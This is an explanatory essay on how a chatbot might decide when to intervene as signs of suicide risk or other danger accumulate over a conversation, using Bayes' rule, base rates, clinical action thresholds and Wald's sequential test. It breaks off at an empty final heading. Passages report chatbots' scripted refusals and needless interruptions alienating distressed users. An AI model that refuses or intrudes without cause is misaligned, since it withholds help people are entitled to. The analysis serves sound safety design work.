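# Deciding when to intervene as evidence about a user builds up over a conversation

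## The choice a chatbot faces at every turn

Many people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for homework, recipes and work email also talk to them about their troubles. A small share of these users are suicidal, losing touch with reality, living with a violent partner or close to hurting someone else. Often this comes out a little at a time, so the chatbot, or the company that runs it, has to judge from partial evidence whether to intervene to protect someone, and judge again with each new message. Statisticians call this a sequential decision and have studied such decisions since the 1940s, when factory inspectors wanted to know how few items they could test before accepting or rejecting a batch. Doctors face a version of it whenever they choose between treating a patient now and ordering another test.

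The system tries to infer a hidden fact, danger, which here means that the user faces or poses a serious risk of harm. An intervention is anything the chatbot or its provider does beyond answering normally to protect the user or others, from asking a gentle question to calling emergency services.

### Five remarks in passing

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a conversation that shows the difficulty of deciding when to intervene. Over 21 messages, a user asks for help with everyday things, such as replying to a friend called Sarah and making a meal from pasta, an egg and little else. Every fifth message also contains a remark about the user's life. In the depression version, these remarks concern withdrawal from other people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep. The mildest version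 of the remark about sleep is "sorry slow, not sleeping well", which almost anyone might type. Three community mental health support workers in London helped to design the material, and two of them set the standard for a good reply. In every scenario, both wanted the chatbot at least to suggest support once the user had made all five remarks.

The experiment presented the same five remarks either one at a time, at messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, or all together in message 21. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the remarks came together and in 3–6% when they were spread out. The rates for the two Claude models fell less, from 68% to 59% for Sonnet 5 and from 97% to 87% for Opus 5. The support workers' expectations hardly differed between the two versions. One worker accepted a weaker reply when the remarks were spread out, in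 one of the nine scenarios.

The test set-up may explain some of the gap. Peart and colleagues used a developer interface, which left out the classifiers and memory that a consumer product adds. They also gave the models no system prompt, switched reasoning off, and graded only the reply to message 21. A model that asked about the user's sleep at message 16, and received a scripted line about dinner, would get no credit for asking.

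OpenAI writes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that looks ordinary may mean something else when it follows signs of distress. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI makes a similar point about requests from users who may harm others. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The two tests differ in content as well as length, so we can't attribute the whole drop to length.

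### Acting, asking, waiting, and what each can cost

After each message, the system can act, ask or wait. Acting means offering a helpline number, refusing part of a request, or alerting a person. Asking means putting a question to the user whose answer would help show whether there is danger. This is both a mild intervention and a way to gather evidence. Waiting means answering normally and reading the next message in light of the earlier ones.

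*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which deals with assistants in general, divides the options slightly differently, into four modes (silent, ask, assist and act). It penalizes each mode for interruption, the burden of questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy. In this scheme, staying silent has no immediate visible effect but lets the assistant keep observing.

A chatbot can get this decision wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when it intervenes although there is no danger. A miss occurs when there is danger and it intervenes too late or not at all.

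False alarms affect far more people than deaths do, and some are more than a small annoyance. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warns that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive or rigid and drive users away. Users have described scripted refusals as "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that for someone in severe distress an abrupt refusal can feel like one more rejection. An intervention can also hurt when the system is right about the danger. One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI during a mental health crisis, was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling one. The crisis was real, but the intervention did not fit the person.

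The third problem is detection delay, the number of messages between when an intervention was first warranted and when it happened. Measuring it requires deciding when intervention was first warranted, and clinicians do not always agree on that. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) asked five licensed psychologists to mark any risk, turn by turn, in 662 simulated conversations. The psychologists mostly agreed on which conversations contained risk. Among the 426 conversations that more than one of them marked as unsafe, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn in 61%, one turn apart in 13%, and further apart in the rest.

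The same study timed a detector made by the authors' employer, Sword Health. In 264 unsafe conversations, the detector's first flag came on the turn the psychologists had marked 55% of the time. It came one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%. The detector caught 92% of unsafe conversations overall, but that figure includes the late flags, which were about a third of the total. Part of the lateness comes from how Areias and colleagues defined a risky turn. They counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist marked it, so the detector was timed against the most cautious psychologist.

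A two-turn delay in intervening may not matter when someone is slowly becoming isolated, but it may matter a great deal if the user is about to log off. If the chatbot waits too long, it misses the chance to intervene.

### How the evidence adds up

Weighing a series of weak signs takes a little probability theory, which is easier to follow with a hypothetical example that uses made-up numbers.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves danger. This share is the base rate, the probability of danger before anyone has read a message. Suppose also that a classifier checks each message for a sign of trouble, which appears in 40% of messages from users in danger and 4% of messages from everyone else. A message with the sign is a signal, meaning an observation that is more common when there is danger than when there is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is, here 40%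 divided by 4%, or 10. A message without the sign is evidence against danger. Users in danger send such messages 60% of the time and other users 96% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.625.

Bayes' rule says how to combine these numbers, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999, one case with danger for every 999 without. The rule is:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

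Dividing the first number in the odds by the sum of the two numbers turns the odds back into a probability. This is the posterior probability, the probability of danger given the messages so far. Suppose the user sends five messages, and the classifier finds the sign in all but the third.

| Message | Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds of danger | Posterior probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
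| Before any | | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | signal | 10 | 10 to 999 | 0.99% |
| 2 | signal | 10 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | no signal | 0.625 | 62.5 to 999 | 5.9% |
| 4 | signal | 10 | 625 to 999 | 38.5% |
| 5 | signal | 10 | 6,250 to 999 | 86.2% |

The first signal makes danger ten times more probable but leaves its probability below 1%, so a system that intervened at that point would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100. By the fifth message, danger is much more likely than not, even though that message is no more alarming than the first.

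Counting conversations gives the same answer. In a million conversations, 1,000 involve danger, and about 15 of those produce exactly this sequence. The sequence also appears in two or three of the other 999,000. So of the roughly 18 conversations that look like this one, about 15 involve danger.

Because the rule only multiplies, the order of the messages doesn't affect the final figure. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, the form many statistical methods use. In base-10 logarithms, where zero means even odds, the example starts at −3, each signal adds 1, each message without a signal subtracts about 0.2, and the total after five messages is 0.8.

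The sequence in the table makes the method look better than it is, though. A user in danger sends a signal in 40% of messages, so five messages contain two signals on average. Two signals and three ordinary messages bring the posterior probability to just 2.4%, and about two thirds of users in danger would be at or below that level after five messages. A system that waits for near-certainty will miss most users in danger for a while, even if it calculates the probabilities correctly.

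Multiplying the ratios is also correct only if the messages are independent pieces of evidence, meaning that once we know whether there is danger, seeing one signal doesn't help us predict whether the next will come. Real messages are rarely independent in this way. Someone who mentions a bad night will probably mention it again, and the repeat adds little evidence. If the second signal in each adjacent pair had a ratio of 2 instead of 10, the final posterior probability in the example would be 20% instead of 86.2%.

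*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found clustering of this sort in the chatbot's side of the conversation. Once a reply contained a given risk factor, the next reply was more likely than usual to contain it, and different risk factors tended to appear in the same reply. This clustering is reason enough to check the assumption on real conversations before trusting a product of many ratios, though it does not prove that the multiplication fails. The same clustering would appear if some conversations were riskier than others throughout.

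### Why rarity matters

A detector that reads a whole conversation and gives one verdict might catch 90% of the cases of danger and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations at the same base rate, 100 involve danger, and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 999 of the other 99,900. Of its 1,089 flags, 90 would be right, or about one in twelve.

A detector that catches nearly all dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary ones can still flag more ordinary conversations than dangerous ones, because ordinary conversations are so much more common. OpenAI compares its position to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

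Medicine has met this problem in suicide prediction. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. A high-risk label from these algorithms had a likelihood ratio of roughly 6.5 to 9.9, close to the 10 of the invented signal. The authors then worked out what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations. For suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%, the label would be right 0.1% of the time. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm it would be right 17% of the time for suicide and 66% of the time for further self-harm. The quality of the evidence is identical in all three, and only the base rate differs. (These algorithms forecast events months ahead, which is harder than noticing distress in a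 message someone has just written.)

Chatbot filters can exceed a ratio of 10 and still produce mostly false alarms when crises are rare. The suicide filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) caught 96.7% of relevant texts and correctly passed 97.8% of the others, and 87.5% of its flags were right. But the published error counts imply that about one in seven test texts concerned suicide. If one in 1,000 did, about 4% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

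Results from real users fall in between. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An automated judge had flagged those six and five others, so only 6 of its 11 flags were right, even though it correctly passed 99.2% of the conversations without such content. Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how many it would miss in general, but they suggest a base rate near 1% on a product that people open to talk about their mental health, ten times that of the invented example. At that base rate, a first signal with a ratio of 10 would bring the posterior probability to 9%.

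A detector's accuracy in one product therefore can't be applied to another without accounting for the base rate in each. A detector whose flags are right only once in twelve times can still be useful, depending on how the chatbot's operator responds to them. If the response is a kind question, asking eleven people needlessly may be acceptable to reach one who is in danger, but almost nobody would accept eleven needless police visits for the same result.

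### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the largest published estimates of how often users show signs of danger. The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.05% for suicide and 0.01% for psychosis or mania.

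WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) put this at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

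To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that define each type of sensitive conversation. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then estimated how much of its real traffic fitted them. It called the result an initial analysis and said the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. WIRED reported that OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it identifies users in distress.

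That gap matters because even a small error rate can distort the measured share of a rare event. Suppose 0.05% of users truly had suicidal indicators, and the measuring system found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. The measured share would be about 0.15%, three times the true share. The measured share could also be too low, for example if the system missed half of the real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers substantially, but its announcement gave no error rates for the prevalence estimates.

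For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, while the share of messages covers both explicit and implicit ones, so we can't learn much about how many such messages each person sends by dividing one by the other. The two categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The figures also don't give the base rate a system needs at the start of a conversation. They count users over a week, and one user may have dozens of conversations in that time, most of them about something else, so the share of conversations is probably lower than the share of users. The invented rate of one in 1,000 is roughly the right size, and no public source supports a more exact one.

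Finally, OpenAI counted signs, which are an imperfect guide to danger. Morrin points out that two people can write similar sentences in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Some of the 0.15% were presumably never in danger, and some users who were in danger wrote nothing the taxonomy would catch.

### Three questions that often run together

A chatbot's reply usually combines three judgments that are useful to separate: how likely danger is, what to do at that likelihood, and whether to wait for more evidence first. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a similar separation for language-model systems in general, between estimating a signal, choosing an action and carrying it out. When one model does everything in a single output, an engineer who finds a bad reply cannot tell which step went wrong.

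The Oxford experiment has this ambiguity. GPT-5.5 may have failed to combine five scattered remarks, or it may have combined them correctly and kept to the task because the user had asked for help with something else. Peart and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible because OpenAI's published guidelines tell its models never to override what the user or developer has asked for, while Anthropic's ask Claude to look after interests that the user has not mentioned. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct. However, the four weaker models fell short in 41–74% of conversations even when all five remarks were in a single message, so difficulty combining scattered remarks cannot fully explain the failures, and better memory would not fix them all.

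According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), even a calibrated risk estimate, one whose stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, does not determine when to intervene. That decision depends on how much better things are expected to go with the intervention than without it. After the fourth message of the invented conversation, the probability of danger is 38.5%, which is high enough to justify asking how the user is doing but, on most views, too low to justify sending police to the door. Each intervention has its own action threshold, the probability above which it does more good than harm.

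The third question depends on what the next message could reveal. *Ask or Answer* (2026), on chatbots that correct health misinformation, gives the rule that a chatbot should ask another question only when the expected value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of carrying on. The same reasoning applies to waiting. One more signal would raise the probability from 38.5% to 86.2%, and a message without one would lower it to 28.1%. The chance that the next message contains a signal is only about 18%. If the system would respond the same way at 28% as at 86%, waiting for the fifth message only adds delay.

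## How probable danger must be before acting

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before starting treatment. The answer depends on how much the treatment helps patients who have the disease and how much it harms patients who don't. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends this reasoning to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. The reasoning works just as well if we replace the disease with danger and the treatment with an intervention.

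### The threshold formula

Suppose the probability of danger is p. Intervening has a net benefit B for a person in danger, which is the difference between how that person fares with the intervention and without it. It has a net harm H for a person who is not in danger, again compared with leaving them alone. On average, intervening does p × B of good and (1 − p) × H of harm, so it is worthwhile when

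p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), so only the ratio of B to H matters. People can set this ratio by deciding how many false alarms they would accept to help one person in danger, without putting an absolute value on a life or an intrusion. Someone who would accept at most nine has a threshold of one in ten. In terms of odds, the rule is to intervene when the odds of danger exceed H/B.

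### Four thresholds for the invented conversation

The table gives illustrative ratios for four interventions. It also shows when the invented conversation, in which four of five messages contained a signal, first passes each threshold. Each ratio compares an intervention with the next milder one, because if a system already offers a crisis line, the decision to send an alert depends only on what the alert would add. The chosen contact is a friend or relative whom the user named in advance.

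| Intervention | Harm to benefit (H:B) | Action threshold | First passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask directly | 1:199 | 0.5% | message 1 (0.99%) |
| Offer a crisis line | 1:49 | 2% | message 2 (9.1%) |
| Alert the chosen contact | 1:9 | 10% | message 4 (38.5%) |
| Call emergency services | 1:1 | 50% | message 5 (86.2%) |

Before the first message, the probability of danger is below all four thresholds, so the system answers normally. The third message, which contains no signal, lowers the probability to 5.9%, which is still high enough for the system to offer the crisis line.

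After the first message, the system should ask a question but not offer a crisis line. The odds of danger at that point are 10 to 999, so 10 of every 1,009 such users are in danger. If a needless question does one unit of harm, asking all of them does 999 units of harm and 1,990 units of good. If a needless offer of a crisis line does one unit of harm, offering it to all of them does 999 units of harm and only 490 units of good.

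The base rate matters as much as the ratios do. After the second message, the probability is 9.1%, just short of the 10% that would justify alerting the contact. If the base rate were one in 900 instead of one in 1,000, the probability would be just over 10%. Nobody knows the base rate that precisely, but a mistake so close to the threshold does little damage on average, because the expected benefit and harm of alerting the contact are nearly equal.

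A larger error in the base rate has larger effects. If the base rate were 1%, as it may be on the mental health chatbot Ash, the system should ask every user a question before they have written anything, and it should call emergency services after only two signals. Few people would accept emergency calls on so little evidence. A developer who got this result should check the inputs, starting with the assumption that a second signal adds as much evidence as the first.

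### When to ask before acting

The 1975 formula assumes the doctor has no more tests to order. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the disease would be too improbable to treat even after a positive result. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would be probable enough to treat even after a negative result. Testing is useful only between the two thresholds, where the result can change the decision.

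The formulas appear in a review of tuberculosis treatment by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. They use the test's sensitivity (Se), the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity (Sp), the share of people without it who test negative:

lower threshold = (1 − Sp) × H / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

upper threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

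Expressed as odds, each threshold is H/B divided by a likelihood ratio. The lower threshold uses the likelihood ratio for a positive result, and the upper threshold uses the ratio for a negative result.

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a test is a direct question. Suppose it asks whether the user feels safe, and 60% of users in danger and 10% of other users give a worrying answer. The likelihood ratio is then 6 for a worrying answer and 0.44 for a reassuring one. These ratios give a lower threshold of 1.8% and an upper threshold of 20% for alerting the chosen contact.

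After the second message of the invented conversation, when the probability of danger is 9.1%, the system should ask the user before it alerts anyone. A worrying answer would raise the probability to 37.5%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 4.3%. After the fourth message, when the probability is 38.5%, the system should alert the contact without asking first, because even a reassuring answer would leave the probability at 21.8%.

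The lower threshold here is 1.8%, while the threshold for asking in the table is 0.5%. They differ because the 1.8% is based only on how the question helps in deciding about the alert. A kind question may also help the user directly, and the answer may show whether to offer a crisis line.

Both formulas leave out the cost and harm of the test itself. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even when the probability is between the two thresholds, especially just above the lower one. A chatbot's question may annoy or upset the user, and the system has to wait a turn for the answer.

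### Whether the intervention works

If an intervention doesn't help, no probability of danger is high enough to justify it, and detecting the danger early has no benefit. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy for ovarian cancer earlier, when a blood marker rose. Starting earlier did not improve survival.

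B includes only the harm that an intervention prevents. Suppose that one in ten users in danger would come to serious harm in the next few days, and that alerting the chosen contact would prevent a fifth of those cases. The alert would then prevent serious harm for 2% of users in danger. Suppose also that every alert, needed or not, is an intrusion 0.2% as bad as the serious harm. Dividing 0.2% by 2% gives a threshold of 10%, the figure in the table. If the alert prevented only a tenth of the cases, the threshold would rise to 20%.

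This kind of calculation can contain an error that Djulbegovic and colleagues call double counting. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. The probability of the disease then already includes the chance of that event, so including that chance in the benefit of treatment counts it again.

A chatbot developer could make the same mistake. In the example, only one in ten users in danger comes to harm, so if a classifier predicts the harm itself, the alert threshold should be 1% instead of 10%. Developers therefore need to know what a score predicts before they set a threshold for it.

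### Is suicide prediction accurate enough to use?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether predictions of suicide are accurate enough to guide care. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies and found that 6% to 17% of the people whom algorithms labeled high-risk later harmed themselves or died by suicide. They judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older questionnaires. They also found that most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

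In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a prediction of suicide risk would have to be to justify the cost of acting on it. They simulated US primary care patients and counted an intervention as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

| | Follow-up contact, mainly by phone | Cognitive behavioral therapy |
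| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Share of flagged patients who must be heading for an attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Share who must be heading for death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.2% |

Therapy prevents more attempts, but it costs about eleven times as much, so it requires a more accurate prediction.

Most of the figures that Spittal and colleagues consider too low are far above these requirements. The accuracy needed depends on the intervention. Even their least favorable case, in which 0.1% of people labeled high-risk in the general population die by suicide within a year, would be accurate enough for follow-up calls, though not for therapy.

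The requirements in the table are probably too lenient, though. They are averages over everyone flagged, so patients who only just qualify have a lower risk than the average. The simulation also doesn't count the distress of patients flagged by mistake. Finally, the trials are consistent with follow-up contact reducing attempts by between 3% and 29%. If the true figure were 3%, the prediction would have to be several times more accurate to justify the calls.

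Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, defend prediction on similar grounds. They argue that frequent false alarms may be acceptable if the label does no harm and leads to help that is useful anyway. They also think the threshold should vary between patients, and might be higher for hospital admission when someone has strong support at home. Fazel helped develop OxSATS, one of the disputed tools. But both authors acknowledge that they knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

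English guidelines are firmer. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* reports that in 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, told clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) calls risk prediction unreliable because suicidal thoughts can change quickly, and recommends working from an understanding of each person's situation.

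The guidelines are largely about a different use of the score than the simulation is, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Ross and colleagues asked when a high score justifies extra help. A hospital that allocates care by score also gives less to people with low scores, which can be deadly. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025) reports that clinicians had classified as low-risk nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide.

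The two thresholds from 1980 support the guidelines here. Spittal and colleagues put the chance that someone who has been in hospital for self-harm will harm themselves again within a year at 16%. They found likelihood ratios of 0.2 to 0.6 for a low-risk label, which would still leave that chance at 4–10%. This is well above any sensible threshold for talking with someone about what they need. Since no score would change that decision, the hospital should offer the conversation to everyone, as Spittal and colleagues recommend. A chatbot that uses risk scores should likewise never treat a low score as a reason to withhold help from a user who asks for it.

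### How physicians set thresholds in practice

Physicians often require a much higher probability of disease before treating than the formula does. For one common form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues calculated treatment thresholds of around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a Rwandan study, 28 health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%, but the threshold researchers calculated from those professionals' estimates of deaths from the disease and from the treatment was only 2.8%. The participants did not greatly misjudge the separate risks, so the gap must arise when they combine them into a decision.

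One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death they caused than about one they failed to prevent. Regret-based versions of the model keep the formula but replace B with the regret of failing to help and H with the regret of doing needless harm. *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) attributes the high tuberculosis thresholds to regret. But when the Rwandan researchers included regret and cost, the calculated threshold rose only from 2.8% to 11.9%, so regret as they measured it explains only a small part of the gap.

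Physicians also change their thresholds with the state of the patient. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors read invented cases of possible tuberculosis in people with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that a patient's threshold changes as they get better or worse. A chatbot's threshold should likewise change with the user's situation. If the situation becomes more urgent, an intervention may become justified even though the probability of danger has not changed.

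*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested the threshold model on 41 people, nearly all of them practicing physicians. They considered three cases of a possible blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot was 50% in each case, but the ratio of treatment's benefit to its harm varied. All 41 would treat when the ratio was high, 40 when it was intermediate and 16 when it was low. The model predicts this pattern. However, its calculation favored treatment even when the ratio was low, and most participants declined to treat in that case although the instructions had explained the principle behind the calculation.

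The same experiment compared three versions of the model: the standard formula, the regret version and a dual-process version, which mixes calculation with gut feeling. The dual-process threshold is

T × [1 + γ / (2(1 − γ)) × (h/H) × (1 − b/h)]

where T is the calculated threshold, H is the calculated harm, b and h are the benefit and harm as the physician feels them, and γ is the weight on feeling, from 0 to just under 1. Suppose that T is 10% and γ is one half. If the felt harm is twice the calculated harm and also twice the felt benefit, the threshold rises to 15%. If the felt harm equals the calculated harm but the felt benefit is twice as large, it falls to 5%.

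The dual-process version fitted the physicians' choices best overall, though not in every case. It had the advantage of using each physician's own ratings of regret, while the standard formula used the same published figures for everyone. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, extended this version to testing and showed that people who decide by feeling alone have no use for a test, because they ignore probabilities. By the same logic, a reviewer alarmed by the mere possibility of suicide would learn nothing useful from another message.

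Physicians can make reasonable decisions without estimating probabilities accurately. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020) gave general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States written cases of possible appendicitis or strep throat. Only 29% of the practitioners' probability estimates for appendicitis and 39% for strep throat were in the correct range, yet their decisions mostly matched the recommendations. Their choices implied that they would start investigating appendicitis at a probability of 52% and treat it at 69%. For strep throat, the figures were 16% and 88%. A company that wants clinicians to help set thresholds will therefore probably learn more by asking what they would do in example conversations than by asking them for a percentage.

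### Who decides how bad a false alarm is

People can agree on the facts and still weigh the harms differently. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale give the example of yearly breast cancer screening for women over 50. For every 1,000 women screened over ten years, it prevents one death and causes 50–200 false alarms and 2–10 unnecessary breast removals. Some women choose screening and others decline it, and neither group is making a mistake.

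Users, families and companies may disagree about a chatbot's interventions in the same way. A parent may think a needless alert is trivial, while the teenager it concerns may see it as a betrayal and stop confiding in anyone. The company may also worry about lawsuits, which are separate from the user's welfare. If it quietly counts its legal risk as part of the harm of missing a real danger, the chatbot will intervene at a lower probability of danger, and more users will face false alarms for the company's benefit.

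One way to set the threshold is to have a group weigh the harms together. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried this with postgraduate students who had worked in health care. Each group listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, and each member then divided 100 points among those harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly, since missing a case means losing the benefit B.

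Four groups considered when to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and all chose thresholds just over 50%. Groups agreed less on when to change HIV treatment, with one choosing 24% and another 42–46%. The method also affected the threshold. When students decided on individual tuberculosis cases instead of dividing points, their choices implied a threshold of about 36%.

Jacobs and colleagues say that future work should include patients, and a panel on chatbots would also need users and families as well as clinicians. But the panel would find it hard to divide 100 points between needless interventions and missed cases for the mildest interventions. To arrive at the illustrative threshold for asking a question, its members would have to give half a point to needless questions and 99.5 to missed cases. It would be easier to ask them how many needless questions they would accept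 to reach one person in danger.

### Duties, rights and hidden thresholds

Some people would reject this way of deciding because they believe a user who confides in a chatbot has a right to confidentiality that no expected benefit to other people can override. At a threshold of 10%, as many as nine in ten of the users whose contacts receive an alert may never have been in danger, and those users bear the intrusion so that someone else can benefit.

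Duties can also require a chatbot to act when the formula would not. If a user plainly asks for a crisis line, the chatbot ought to provide one, even if a classifier puts the probability of danger at 0.1%. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale's principles of rational medicine include duties to individuals and patients' right to take part in decisions, as well as the total good.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a company has a threshold even if it refuses to calculate one. A company that calls emergency services only when danger is at least 90% probable acts as if a needless call were nine times as bad as a missed case. A company that never calls has a threshold of 100%. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the related point that AI offers a chance to state the values behind medical decisions openly instead of leaving them to professionals' unspoken judgment. Publishing a threshold also makes it easier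 for users to object to it.

This reply is correct about what rules do, but it does not show that every rule rests on a comparison of harms and benefits. Someone who keeps a secret because they promised to would keep it even if a false alarm did half as much harm. Rights also depend on facts other than probability. Two users may both have a 38.5% probability of being in danger, but only one may have agreed in advance to let the system alert a friend. For the other, the system has to choose among the remaining interventions, which changes the comparison behind each threshold. For example, calling emergency services now has to be better than offering a crisis line, because the system cannot alert a friend.

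## Acting now or waiting for another message

When the probability of danger passes an action threshold, intervening now is better than never intervening, but reading one more message first may be better still. In statistics, a stopping rule is a rule for choosing between acting now and waiting, based on the evidence so far.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the best-known stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). The test multiplies likelihood ratios as Bayes' rule does, but leaves out the base rate. If the product reaches an upper boundary, the system concludes that there is danger and intervenes. If it falls to a lower boundary, the system concludes that there is no danger and stops watching. Otherwise, the system reads the next message.

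The developer sets the boundaries by choosing two error rates. One, α, is the share of users not in danger for whom the system intervenes anyway. The other, β, is the share of users in danger whom the system clears. The boundaries are then approximately

upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α)

The upper boundary has this form because a share 1 − β of users in danger end up there, compared with a share α of everyone else. A user in danger is therefore (1 − β)/α times as likely to end up there as a user who is not. The same argument gives the lower boundary.

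Suppose the developer accepts false alarms for 0.1% of users who are not in danger and misses for 10% of users who are. The upper boundary is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, and the lower boundary is about 0.1. In the invented conversation, the product after each message is 10, 100, 62.5, 625 and 6,250, so the system intervenes after the fifth. Three signals in a row would have been enough. If the conversation had opened with five ordinary messages, the product would have fallen to 0.095 and the system would have stopped monitoring.

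The boundaries are approximate because the product usually overshoots them, as it does here by landing on 6,250, and this makes false alarms rarer than planned. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, proves that the false alarm rate cannot exceed 1 divided by the upper boundary. With the invented signal rates, the test has a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, half of what the developer was willing to accept, and it misses 9.4% of users in danger.

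How often an intervention is right still depends on the base rate. At one in 1,000, 64% of the test's interventions would be right, but at one in 10,000, only 15% would be. A developer who has already chosen an action threshold should therefore calculate the required product from that threshold and the base rate. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the 10% threshold for alerting the chosen contact requires a product of 111, far below 900.

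### The fewest messages for a given error rate

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any other test whose two error rates are no higher than this test's needs at least as many observations on average, both when there is danger and when there is not.

With the invented signal rates, a simpler rule that reads a fixed number of messages before deciding has to read at least 18 to meet the same two targets. If it intervenes when five or more of the 18 contain a signal, it misses 9.4% of users in danger and raises false alarms for 0.06% of the others. Wald's test has almost exactly the same error rates, but it decides after an average of 10.5 messages for users in danger and 6.6 for everyone else.

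*The sequential probability ratio test* points out that the theorem also rules out a test that reaches users in danger sooner by taking longer over other users.

The proof assumes that there are exactly two possibilities, that the statistician knows how probable each observation is under both, and that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. It also measures delay by counting observations. That suits a factory inspector, for whom each test costs about the same whether the batch is good or bad. But when a chatbot waits for another message, the delay does little harm if the user is safe and may do a great deal if the user isn't. The theorem doesn't account for this harm, so it can't determine how long the chatbot should wait.

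### What one more message is worth

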